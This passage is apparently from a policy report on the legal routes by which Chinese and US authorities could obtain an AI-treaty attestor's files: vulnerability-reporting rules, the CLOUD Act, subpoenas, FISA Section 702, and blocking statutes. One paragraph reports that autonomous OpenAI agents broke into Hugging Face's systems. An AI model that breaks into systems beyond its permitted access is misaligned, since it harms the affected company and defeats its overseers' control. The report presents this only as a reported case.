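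A could challenge a penalty under Article 68, which gives it 60 days to ask for an administrative review and, if the review goes against it, 15 days to sue. A could therefore refuse a secret demand and sue over the resulting penalty, which partly answers the lawyer who told Yang that companies could not sue over such a demand. But Zhong Lun notes that the penalty usually stays in force during the case.

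### Flaws that A finds

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued rules on vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or hardware that attackers can exploit. A company must report flaws in its own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The rules encourage outsiders to report flaws but do not require it. Each report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features, harm and reach, according to SESEC, a European standards project in China.

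Others read the duty more broadly. A chapter in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, extends the two-day deadline to network operators. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, think that companies must report flaws in products they merely use, and that researchers apparently must report flaws in other companies' code. They cite Alibaba's cloud business, which regulators suspended from a partnership after it failed to report a serious flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba did not make. Duan and Xie set out the duties category by category, and their reading is probably closer to the text, but A would be unwise to rely on it after the Alibaba case.

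The ministry passes reports to the police and to CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. Cary and Del Rosso found that the organisations with access to CNCERT's database include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, a US health insurer. In an interview with The World (2024), Cary compared this to making US companies report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency and then telling the CIA and the NSA to partner with that agency on the database.

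This evidence shows that state security has a route to the reports, but not that any particular report was used in an attack. There is some indirect evidence of such use. Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect, and called this a likely result of the rules, though Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data does not make a trend. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the rules aim to prevent leaks and explicitly support reporting flaws to a product's makers, including foreign ones. That is accurate, but the spokesperson did not say who reads the reports inside China.

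If A found a flaw in C's software and told C, C would have two days to report it. A is more likely to run into trouble when it tests whether a model can write attack software, because a capable model may discover real, unknown flaws in other companies' products. The security researcher Eugenio Benincasa told Insurance Journal (2026) that as Chinese firms get better at finding flaws, their discoveries can translate more directly into offensive use because those firms work so closely with the state. On Duan and Xie's reading, A would not have to report such flaws. But the rules forbid those who look for flaws from giving undisclosed ones to any foreign organisation except the product's maker, so a Beijing attestor could tell U that C's model was dangerous but could not show U the evidence.

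It is less clear whether the rules cover ways of getting round a model's safeguards. They apply to "network products", and a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin is not a software flaw in the ordinary sense. But the authorities already record flaws in AI software. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) describes an April 2026 bulletin from a state database about a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities. A should plan for the possibility that officials will treat safeguard failures as vulnerabilities too.

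### The five items

Suppose A is based in Beijing and holds all five items for both developers. State security could most easily get the training logs and code samples through Article 35 of the Data Security Law, which does not require it to suspect anyone of wrongdoing. The article would apply even to code that U wrote in California, because A handles it in China.

The state can demand the results of dangerous-capability tests just as easily. They are also the only item A might have to report without being asked, if they contain software flaws and the broader reading of the vulnerability rules is right.

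An agency would probably use the Counterespionage Law to obtain the staff correspondence. A Chinese employee who secretly tells A about C's false logs may be an espionage suspect under Article 4, and Article 32 would then require A to disclose what it knows. A's promise of anonymity to C's staff is therefore weaker than any promise it makes to the developers, and the employee could lose much more than a trade secret. For U's staff, the main risk is still recruitment by a foreign intelligence service.

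The private signing key also counts as data under the broad definition in Article 3. If the key is an ordinary file, the agency could demand a copy under Article 35 and sign a false finding itself, even if A could resist an order to sign one.

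## What can US courts and investigators obtain under the CLOUD Act and ordinary orders?

An attestor with no people or property in China might still store its files with a US cloud company or open an office in Washington. US criminal investigators could then get the files by ordering either the cloud company or the attestor to hand them over. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which has drawn a lot of foreign criticism, concerns only orders to cloud companies and similar providers. Orders to the attestor itself rest on older powers and often require less evidence.

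### A warrant for emails in Dublin

In 2013 federal investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's email account after a judge found probable cause that someone was using it for drug trafficking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, Microsoft handed over basic account information kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails because it stored them in Dublin. Microsoft accepted that its US staff could open the emails, but disputed that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, applied to data abroad.

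A trial court held Microsoft in contempt. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York reversed that ruling, because courts presume that US statutes apply only within the country unless Congress provides otherwise. Several courts elsewhere disagreed in cases about Google accounts. The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in early 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act that March, before the Court ruled. Investigators got a new warrant for the same emails, and the Court declared the case moot.

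The Justice Department maintains that the Act created no new power and only restored what everyone had done before 2016. Swire and Daskal, two American legal scholars who answered foreign questions about the Act in writing, think the department would probably have won in the Supreme Court. *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*, by Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, also concludes that the Act mainly confirmed earlier rulings, though Swire worked on both pieces. The department's claim is mostly right but a little too strong, since the Act did overturn the law as it stood in New York. Repealing the CLOUD Act would therefore not protect A's files from the older powers.

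### Is an attestor a "provider"?

The CLOUD Act added section 2713 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under this section, a provider of an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service" must preserve or disclose the contents of communications and the customer records in its "possession, custody, or control" as the rest of the statute requires, even if they are stored abroad. A provider therefore can't refuse an order just because the data is outside the United States, but investigators still need to obtain the order.

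The CLOUD Act covers only two kinds of provider, not every company that holds data. Swire and Daskal explain that an electronic communication service lets its users send or receive electronic messages, and that a remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public.

An attestor that merely holds files is probably neither an electronic communication service nor a remote computing service, because it doesn't offer storage to the public and takes material from two developers in order to inspect it. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (section 2703) supports this conclusion. For remote computing services, its rules on stored content apply only to content that the provider holds solely for storage or processing and has no authority to read for any other service, whereas an attestor has to read the files to do its job.

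It is less clear whether the Act covers A's email. Swire and Daskal note that a company may count as a communication provider just because it gives its employees email accounts. If A ran its own mail server, or a portal through which C's staff could write to it, the Act might cover A for those messages but not for the training logs. The distinction would rarely help A, because investigators can also demand the messages from A as an ordinary holder of documents.

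### Orders to A's cloud or email company

A's suppliers clearly are providers. What investigators need from a judge depends on what they want from the supplier.

| What investigators want | What they need | What they must show first |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's name, address, payment details, session times and network addresses | A subpoena | Nothing to a judge, though the provider can challenge it |
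| Other records, such as who emailed whom and when | A court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
| The contents of emails and stored files | A warrant | Probable cause that a crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it |
| A freeze on whatever the provider now has | A request | Nothing |

The statute still allows a subpoena or a lesser court order for some contents, such as emails more than 180 days old, if the government notifies the customer. Swire and Daskal say the Justice Department has sought warrants for all contents since a 2010 appeals court ruling, and they think the Supreme Court now effectively requires warrants. A warrant must also describe the data it covers. They call the warrant standard possibly the strictest in the world for police access to communications. It is stricter than Article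 35 of China's Data Security Law, which does not mention a court.

The freeze would interfere with A's scheduled deletions. At an agency's request, a provider must preserve existing records for 90 days, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. If A told the cloud company to erase C's logs on the first of the month and the freeze arrived the day before, A might see an empty folder while the company kept a copy. The statute also bars A and the developers from suing the cloud company for obeying an order.

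A can make this route less useful by encrypting files before uploading them and keeping the key. At the House Judiciary Committee hearing *Foreign Influence on American's Data Through the CLOUD Act* (2025), Susan Landau, a professor of cyber security at Tufts University, said that nobody can decrypt files on a company's servers if only the user has the key, as with Apple's strongest setting for cloud storage. A warrant to the company would then produce only scrambled data, and investigators would have to approach A, so A would at least know about the demand.

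### What a company controls

The CLOUD Act does not define "possession, custody, or control", but US courts have used the phrase for decades in other kinds of cases. Hemmings and colleagues sort those cases by legal control, which is a right to obtain the material, and day-to-day control, which is the practical ability to get it in the course of business. They think complete control of either kind would most likely be enough, and partial control of both may be. They also find that courts are more willing to order production from parties to a case than from outsiders, since a party has a motive to hide evidence. They present this as a guide to the cases, not a formula.

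Under this test, a US company that wholly owns an Irish subsidiary would have trouble arguing that the subsidiary's files are beyond its control, because an owner can normally give its subsidiary instructions. A is better placed if it is a Swiss foundation with a separately incorporated US subsidiary, because the subsidiary has no right to demand files from Geneva. But if the subsidiary's staff can open the Geneva files on any working day, a court could find that the subsidiary has day-to-day control of them and order it to produce them. The remedy, as with the foundation's Beijing office, is to keep certain files off the local system, in this case C's.

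The court must also have jurisdiction over the company. Swire and Daskal say that these orders do not reach a European company operating exclusively outside the United States, and that US courts cannot issue a warrant to a company outside US territory. Whether a company does enough US business to create jurisdiction depends on the facts. The US owner of a European data centre is within jurisdiction even if the data centre is not.

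### Orders to A itself

Investigators can also subpoena A for the files. In serious federal cases the subpoena usually comes from a grand jury, a group of 16 to 23 people who examine evidence and decide whether to charge someone. Prosecutors do not have to show a judge probable cause first, even for files they would need a warrant to get from the cloud company.

The leading cases on records abroad involve the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank. As Hemmings and colleagues recount, a grand jury investigating drug trafficking subpoenaed the bank's Miami branch in the early 1980s for financial records about two people and three companies from branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law prohibited the disclosure. The courts rejected the objection and held the bank in contempt. The appeals court decided that the US interest in tracing drug money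 was significant enough to justify the demand.

The bank's position was much like A's. It was not the suspect, and it held customers' confidential records under a foreign secrecy law. But the bank's Miami and Cayman branches belonged to a single corporation, so the cases do not settle what happens when the US office is a separate company. A foundation that opened a US branch would be in a weaker position than one that set up a US subsidiary and kept it away from the files.

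A subpoena can also require testimony. An inspector who came to California to examine U's data centre could receive one there and have to answer questions about C, including about things A had never written down.

If investigators don't trust A to comply, they can get a search warrant for its US premises. They need probable cause, but A gets no chance to contest the warrant before the agents arrive. Agents often copy whole devices and sort through them later. If they suspected C of a crime and A kept both developers' files on one server, they could end up with U's files too.

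Regulators and parties to private lawsuits can subpoena documents, as criminal investigators can. If a former partner sued U for stealing its training methods, the partner could ask for A's copies of U's code. The same "possession, custody, or control" test applies in civil cases, although A would benefit from not being a party to the lawsuit. A judge could also limit who saw the code.

### When A or its supplier could refuse

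US investigators can use these criminal powers only if they suspect a crime that US courts can try. Interest in C's training methods isn't enough. But the crime need not relate to the promises A is checking. If prosecutors suspected that someone had smuggled export-controlled AI chips to C, for example, A's confirmed register of C's chips would be excellent evidence, even if C had kept every promise it made to U.

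The Justice Department also points to a US policy against stealing foreign companies' trade secrets to help American competitors. Swire and Daskal quote this policy and note that stealing trade secrets is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. This should make C less afraid that prosecutors will pass its code to U. It's less reassuring about the government using the code itself, since the policy concerns commercial advantage and not national security.

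Anyone who receives an order can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. Swire and Daskal list several possible grounds, including that no law authorises the order, that it is unduly burdensome, that a legal privilege protects the material, or that another country's law forbids disclosure. Privilege would help A's lawyers more than its inspectors, because federal courts do not recognise a general privilege for auditors. Objections based on legal authority or burden could narrow a demand for everything A has, but would help less against a request for one set of logs.

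The CLOUD Act added a procedure for objecting to orders that conflict with foreign law, but A's supplier could not use it to protect C. The provider must object within 14 days and reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a country with a data-sharing agreement under the Act. The United Kingdom has such an agreement. For countries without one, including China, judges rely on comity, a general doctrine of respect for foreign states' laws and interests. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts and commentators have often called comity vague, and the Bank of Nova Scotia lost when it relied on the doctrine.

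### Who may tell A, and who may tell the developers

Providers may tell a customer about an order unless a court forbids it. The government doesn't have to notify the customer when it has a warrant, so A would depend on its supplier for a warning. Section 2705 of the U.S. Code (2018) lets a court block that warning with a nondisclosure order if it finds reason to believe that notice would result in danger to someone's safety, flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, serious harm to an investigation, or delay of a trial. Harm to an investigation is a broad enough ground to fit many cases.

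The statute sets no maximum length for these orders. Justice Department guidance from 2017 generally limited them to a year. In the debate recorded in *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2026), Representative Jamie Raskin said that the department's current policy allows three years and that the department can ignore it at will. The bill's sponsor, Scott Fitzgerald, said that Google received more than 24,000 subpoenas covering nearly 54,000 accounts in the second half of 2024, and that secrecy orders accompanied nearly all such demands. Fitzgerald was arguing for his own bill and did not say how many orders were issued. But Raskin, who is from the other party, also described the application process as little more than box-checking.

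Under such an order, A could honestly assure C that it had received no demand while its email company was handing over C's correspondence.

The NDO Fairness Act would limit most nondisclosure orders to 90 days, and a judge could extend them only by making fresh written findings. The judge would also have to consider whether someone less risky, such as the customer's lawyer, could be told. When the order expired, the government would have to notify the customer and provide a copy of the disclosed data on request. The House passed the bill unanimously on 31 August 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Fitzgerald's *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives* (2026), and senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill in January. The Act would help A considerably, but because A is the customer entitled to notice, U and C would find out only if A told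 them.

An order to A itself is usually easier to reveal. Section 2705 lets courts forbid providers to disclose orders, but A probably doesn't count as a provider for most of its files. Federal grand jury rules bind jurors and prosecutors to secrecy, but generally not subpoena recipients. A could therefore promise to tell the developers about an ordinary grand jury subpoena, although tipping off a suspect to obstruct an investigation would be a crime. It could not make the same promise about intelligence demands, which fall under other laws with their own secrecy rules.

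### A bill that would make auditors report

All of these orders require someone to start an investigation or a lawsuit. Some proposed audit laws would instead send auditors' findings to the government routinely. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It is not law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

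The sponsors' text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and creates two kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. The developer could require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and could forbid copying. The developer would publish a redacted report and send the government an unredacted copy.

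The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would:

- send a report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at least every six months, at the same moment as it sends it to the developer;
- keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years;
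- give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to both on request;
- tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

None of these duties depends on a court order or a suspected crime. A verifier that failed to meet them could lose its licence. The bill exempts the material from public records requests and directs the Under Secretary to make rules protecting trade secrets. Those provisions protect U from its competitors and the public, but the US government would still have all the material.

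The bill would give auditors far better access than they usually get now. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report. A government could obtain little from auditors with such limited access, but a suspicious rival would not rely on their findings.

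An attestor working under a private agreement between U and C would not be a licensed verifier, so these duties would not apply to it. Developers should not use one body for both jobs, even though the verifier would already know U's systems, because supporting materials that A had promised to delete would become records it had to keep for five years. Doing even part of a verifier's work as a subcontractor would bring the same obligations.

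C might also need its own verifier, because the bill defines a developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model. That could include a big Chinese company with US customers. If C hired A as its verifier, A would have to send its assessment of C directly to the US government.

### Which of A's files are easiest to get?

Of the five things A holds, the CLOUD Act most clearly covers its correspondence with staff, because these are electronic messages that an email company probably stores. Investigators would need a warrant to read the messages, but only a court order to get records of who wrote to A. Those records could identify the employee who reported C's false logs, whose name may be more sensitive than what the employee wrote. If that employee used a personal account with a US provider, investigators could subpoena the name and network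 addresses attached to it.

Prosecutors can get training logs and code samples more easily from A than from its cloud company, because a grand jury subpoena to A doesn't require probable cause. They are more likely to want the logs, which could help prove an export offence, than the code, which would mostly matter in a trade secret theft case.

The results of dangerous-capability tests are harder for criminal investigators to obtain at present. Training a model that could help someone make a weapon is not in itself a federal crime, so prosecutors would need to suspect something else. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would probably receive these results before anything else.

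The private signing key is the least likely target. Agents seeking a search warrant for it would have to explain why it was evidence of a crime, which would be difficult unless they suspected A of issuing false findings. They might still obtain it by accident if A kept it on the same server as the logs.

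## What can US intelligence agencies obtain now that Section 702 has lapsed?

US intelligence agencies do not have to suspect a crime before they collect C's training logs. Their main way of getting help from US companies has been Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law on spying inside the United States. It lets the agencies make communications and cloud companies hand over the messages and files of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person.

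Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026 and had not restored it as of 4 December. The surveillance has continued because a court approved it in March for up to a year, and that approval remains valid even though the law has expired.

### From a yearly approval to one engineer's emails

The process starts with a certification in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence set out the kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies will collect and the rules they will follow. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the approved topics so far are foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drugs. The rules cover how agencies choose targets, handle information about Americans, and later search what they have collected.

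The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. It also examines how well the agencies have followed the rules, and can limit or end the programme if it is dissatisfied. It doesn't approve individual targets.

Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI choose which email addresses and phone numbers to target. For each one, they must write down facts indicating that its user is a foreigner outside the United States and is likely to have, receive or communicate intelligence on an approved topic. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterwards.

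The government then sends a company a directive, an order to immediately provide whatever help the collection requires. The company must keep the collection secret, so it can't warn its customer. It can ask the surveillance court to cancel the directive, but the customer, who doesn't know about it, can't.

Suppose the NSA wants to know how fast C's models are improving, and an engineer at C's office in Hangzhou sends logs to A through a US email service. An analyst records why the engineer qualifies as a target, and the email company starts copying the engineer's messages to the agency. No judge reviews the decision to target the engineer, and neither A nor C hears about it. The NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center may receive data from the programme and search it later under their own rules.

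ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, up 20% from 291,824 the year before. It stresses that the law forbids bulk collection and that analysts must justify every target. Those rules limit the programme, but with this many targets it clearly extends beyond a few suspected spies and terrorists.

### Who can be a target

The legal definition of foreign intelligence is broad enough to cover much of what A holds. It includes information about a foreign power or foreign territory that relates to US national defence, security or foreign affairs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Logs showing how much computing power a leading Chinese developer has would easily meet this definition, even if C had done nothing wrong.

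The approved topics are narrower. A private Chinese developer is not obviously an entity related to a foreign government, although ODNI doesn't define the phrase and an analyst could point to state investors or military customers. Tests of whether C's model can help someone make a biological weapon could fall under the topic of weapons of mass destruction. C therefore can't safely assume that the topics exclude its staff.

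U's staff have much better protection. Section 702 forbids targeting anyone inside the United States, and it forbids targeting "US persons" anywhere, which include citizens, permanent residents and US companies. An agency could not use it to target U or an American engineer on U's staff. (A British engineer in U's London office would be fair game.)

A could also be a target itself. The rules allow agencies to target a foreign organisation because they expect it to possess foreign intelligence. A Swiss foundation whose job includes holding C's training logs meets that description.

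If A were a target, the agencies would also collect U's messages to A, which is officially called incidental collection. In 2025 the FBI searched Section 702 data using 7,413 terms associated with Americans, and the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 7,724. The main reform that Congress is debating would require a warrant for such searches. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, infers that a warrant rule would not help foreigners outside the United States. The rule would therefore help U but not C.

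A directive to the cloud company, like a criminal warrant, yields only scrambled data if A alone has the key. The anoni.net article points out that account details and connection records remain readable, so the agencies could still learn which of C's employees wrote to A.

### What continued after 12 June

Congress briefly extended Section 702 twice in spring 2026 while members argued about reforms. The second extension, *S. 4465* (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 April to 12 June. No further extension passed.

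Under the transition rules in the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, any existing order, authorisation or directive stays in effect until its own expiry date, even after Section 702 lapses. Companies can still challenge directives, and the law still protects them from lawsuits for obeying them. The surveillance court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, according to *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants stronger privacy rules. The government has not published the court's order.

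The surveillance court has held that directives remained valid after the law behind them expired, and that it could still enforce them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government had served the directives on Yahoo in 2007 under the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702. Yahoo refused to comply, and the Act expired in February 2008 while the two sides were still in court. The appeals court upheld the decision without discussing the expiry. Congress has since made the transition rules clearer, so a company arguing today that its directives lapsed with the law would have a weaker case than Yahoo did.

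The government also threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day for refusing, and Yahoo gave in. The Brennan Center says companies now face penalties of at least that much. In the earlier example, A expected to lose $1 million by secretly obeying a state. Fines of $250,000 a day would exceed that on the fifth day and keep growing, unlike China's fines for refusing to hand over data.

The case also shows the danger of secrecy, because Yahoo fought harder than a customer could reasonably expect but couldn't tell its customers that it was fighting or that it had lost. The public learned years later that Yahoo was the company involved.

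Some companies may comply less readily during a lapse. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some providers began refusing directives in 2024, when Section 702 was close to expiring but still in force. If a company refused now, the government could ask the surveillance court to compel it, and Defense One (2026) notes that the court typically has up to 30 days to rule. An email company's refusal might therefore gain C a few weeks, but not much more.

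Defense One also reported doubts about whether agencies can add new targets under the existing certifications. They probably can, because the transition rules keep all the relevant law in force for a continuing authorisation, and analysts, not the court, choose the targets under it.

It is less clear whether the government can send a directive to a company that did not have one on 12 June. The transition rules expressly preserve existing directives. The government could argue that the power to issue new ones survives along with the authorisation, but The Washington Times reported that companies could refuse new requests. An attestor that opened this autumn could argue that it may refuse a new directive, but this would help it little if it stored its files with a large cloud company that had received a directive before June.

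### Whether Congress will bring it back

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. Supporters want it restored before the new Congress takes office in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by the Republican senator Mike Rounds to attach the restoration to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a vote before January because he expects the next Congress to demand a very different law.

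More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill to renew Section 702. As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal.

A should plan for Section 702 to return in some form. The government attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to it (Michigan Public, 2026), and even prominent critics want to reform it rather than abandon it. Senator Ron Wyden, who has helped block renewal, said he would like a programme that ensures both liberty and security (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). An attestor would need to keep C's files safe for years, so what the next version of the law allows matters more to it than a gap of a few months.

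### Could A receive a directive?

Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a directive. The original definition covered telecoms carriers, email services, public cloud storage and other communication providers with access to messages. In 2022 an unnamed company persuaded the surveillance court that it fell outside the definition, and the appeals court agreed in 2023. The Intercept (2024) reported that a senator later identified the company as a data centre.

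The court's reasoning would have helped A. According to unnamed sources in an account published by NCJA, a US criminal justice association, a data centre service did not qualify as a provider because it does not itself let users send or receive messages. The law firm ZwillGen (2023) says the court considered each of the company's services separately. Under that approach, A might have been a provider when it ran a message portal for C's staff, but not when it inspected C's logs.

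Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It made exceptions for hotels and similar accommodation, homes, community facilities and places that serve food. The definition already included the employees and agents of the companies covered, and Congress added their custodians.

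The Brennan Center's *RISAA’s Surveillance Expansion* argues that almost every US business, including commercial landlords, now qualifies, since most provide some service and have a wifi router. It also argues that drafters chose vague wording to avoid revealing that they had data centres in mind. ZwillGen's lawyers had similarly argued that "custodian" in an earlier draft could cover even a firm that cleaned the premises.

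The Senate Intelligence Committee disagreed about how the government would use the wording. Its *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), published in the Congressional Record, describes the change as intended to cover only the type of service in the court case, provided by an "extremely small" number of companies. The Justice Department promised to give Congress a classified list of those companies and to report every six months on how it applied the definition.

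The Brennan Center is right about what the statute's words cover, though the committee may well be right about how the government applies them. The words matter more for A, because a committee's statement of intent does not bind the government as a statute would, and A cannot see the classified list. The words appear to cover a US office that inspects AI developers, since it provides a service, has servers that store messages, and isn't a hotel, a home, a community centre or a restaurant.

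Congress has had several chances to write the narrower intent into law. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2025 would have limited directives under the new wording to the type of service at issue in the court case. Restore the Fourth, a privacy group, published the text and objected that the public still would not know which service that was, because the court opinions are redacted. Negotiators left the limit out of the final defence bill in December 2024, according to The Record.

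The later proposals have not passed either. Rep. Lofgren's office says the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would renew Section 702 for four years and repeal the 2024 expansion. A summary from Sen. Lee's office describes a bill that would instead require the government to show the surveillance court that a company's technical help was necessary and narrowly tailored. Repeal would help A more, because it would remove most of the uncertainty about whether A was covered.

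A's location affects whether it could be a target and whether it could receive a directive:

| Attestor | Could agencies target it under Section 702? | Could it receive a directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss foundation with no US office, using a US cloud company | Yes | Not realistically, but its cloud company could |
| Swiss foundation with a separate US subsidiary | The foundation, yes; the subsidiary, no | The subsidiary might, on the 2024 wording |
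| US foundation with all its staff in Washington | No | Possibly, on the 2024 wording |

A US foundation could never be a target under Section 702, but the agencies could target C's engineers in Hangzhou and direct the foundation to supply the messages and files those engineers had sent it. Moving A to Geneva would remove that risk but let the agencies target A directly through its US suppliers. A Swiss foundation with its own servers, no US suppliers and no US office would avoid both problems under Section 702, though its messages to U would probably still pass through U's US email company.

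### What individual court orders would allow

If Congress does nothing, the remaining Section 702 authorisations will expire in March 2027. The government would then generally need a separate order from the surveillance court for each target, under Title I of FISA. An application must identify or describe the target, explain what information the government wants and how long the surveillance will last, and have the Attorney General's approval. The court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses or is about to use the account or place to be monitored.

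That test would protect C much better than Section 702 does. FISA's definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments and organisations that they direct and control, but a private company doesn't qualify just because it is Chinese. Officials might cite the National Intelligence Law as evidence of control, but the law's duty to help when asked is much weaker than control. The court also sometimes refuses applications. In January 2025 it rejected one from the FBI because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power was using each of the places the FBI wanted to monitor.

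An attestor run by the Chinese state would be an easy case because it would be part of a foreign government, while an independent Swiss foundation would be a hard one. This is a good reason for A to keep both governments off its board.

These orders cover far fewer targets than Section 702 did. ODNI counts 606 targets in 2025 under all the FISA powers that require probable cause, 557 of them foreigners. Section 702 had more than 570 times as many targets. The agencies would probably drop most of the Section 702 targets if they had to justify each one to a judge, but a leading Chinese AI developer might be important enough for officials to apply for an order.

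Title I reaches fewer targets, but it can require help from more kinds of people. The court can order a landlord, a custodian or any other specified person to assist with the surveillance and keep it secret, even if they are not a communications provider. If the court accepted that C was a foreign power, it could order A's US office to help monitor the portal C used. Title III of FISA allows secret physical searches on similar grounds, so agents could also copy a disk in A's office without A noticing.

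The FBI can use a national security letter to demand a customer's name, address and billing records from a communications company without a judge's approval, and it usually bans the company from telling the customer. The FBI can't use these letters to get the contents of messages, but the records could help it identify the employee who told A that C's logs were false.

### Spying without a company's help

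None of these limits applies when the NSA collects abroad without compelling anyone. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, allows the agencies to intercept foreign communications outside the United States. If A sent C's logs from Beijing to Geneva without encryption, the NSA could copy them from a cable on the way. It would not need the surveillance court's approval to target a foreigner like C's engineer, and no company would receive an order it could challenge.

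Shortly before Section 702 expired, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The president could use such an order to direct agencies to collect more by their own means. It could not replace Section 702 directives, because a president cannot compel private companies by executive order, as an official told The Washington Times. An attestor can best protect itself against direct collection by agencies the same way it would against thieves, for example by using strong encryption and keeping little on machines connected to the internet.

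Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, restricts the purposes of electronic spying under FISA and Executive Order 12333. It bans agencies from collecting foreign companies' trade secrets to give US companies a competitive advantage, but allows them to collect the same secrets to protect the national security of the US or its allies. President Obama had adopted a similar rule in 2014, and the first Trump administration kept it. The 2022 order was still in force in September 2025, when an EU court dismissed a challenge to the transatlantic data agreement that depends on it.

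Like the policy that the Justice Department cites to reassure foreign companies, the ban still allows collection for national security. Because the US government treats advanced AI as a national security matter, an agency could collect C's code to find out what Chinese models can do. If U also had defence contracts, officials might persuade themselves that helping U improve its models protected national security too.

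C would also have trouble enforcing the ban. The order lets foreigners complain about unlawful surveillance only if they come from a country that the Attorney General has approved. China has not been approved, so C's engineers could not complain, although A's Swiss staff could. A president can also change or revoke the order without Congress, and need not publish every change to the permitted purposes. C would therefore have to check that the ban still stood before handing over its files, and might not hear if the rules changed afterwards.

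## What happens when one state demands what the other forbids?

Suppose A is a Swiss foundation with branches in Washington and Beijing, and it keeps C's training logs on a server in Beijing. If a US grand jury investigating chip smuggling subpoenas the logs, the US can punish A for refusing to hand them over. But China can punish A for obeying, under several blocking rules, which are laws that forbid obeying another state's demand or giving it information without permission.

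China's blocking rules give the attestor a legal reason to refuse US demands, but a US court can still order it to break those rules. The rules also cover only demands from foreign states, so they don't keep the US developer's files from the Chinese government.

### Files stored in China

Article 36 of the Data Security Law fits this example best. In the National People's Congress's English version, it forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. An organisation that breaks this rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $148,000). If the consequences are serious, regulators can fine it up to 5 million yuan (about $740,000) and revoke its licence. The top fine is ten times the most A could be fined under the same law for refusing to give data to China's own police.

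China's fines alone would barely change A's decision. In the earlier example, A expected to lose $1 million by secretly obeying a state. Suppose A also has a 50% chance of being caught by China and paying its top fine. Obeying the US would then cost A an expected $1.37 million. If a US court fined A $250,000 a day for refusing, the rate the government threatened Yahoo with, refusing would cost more than obeying from the sixth day instead of the fifth. Losing its Chinese licence would matter much more to A, because it could no longer inspect C.

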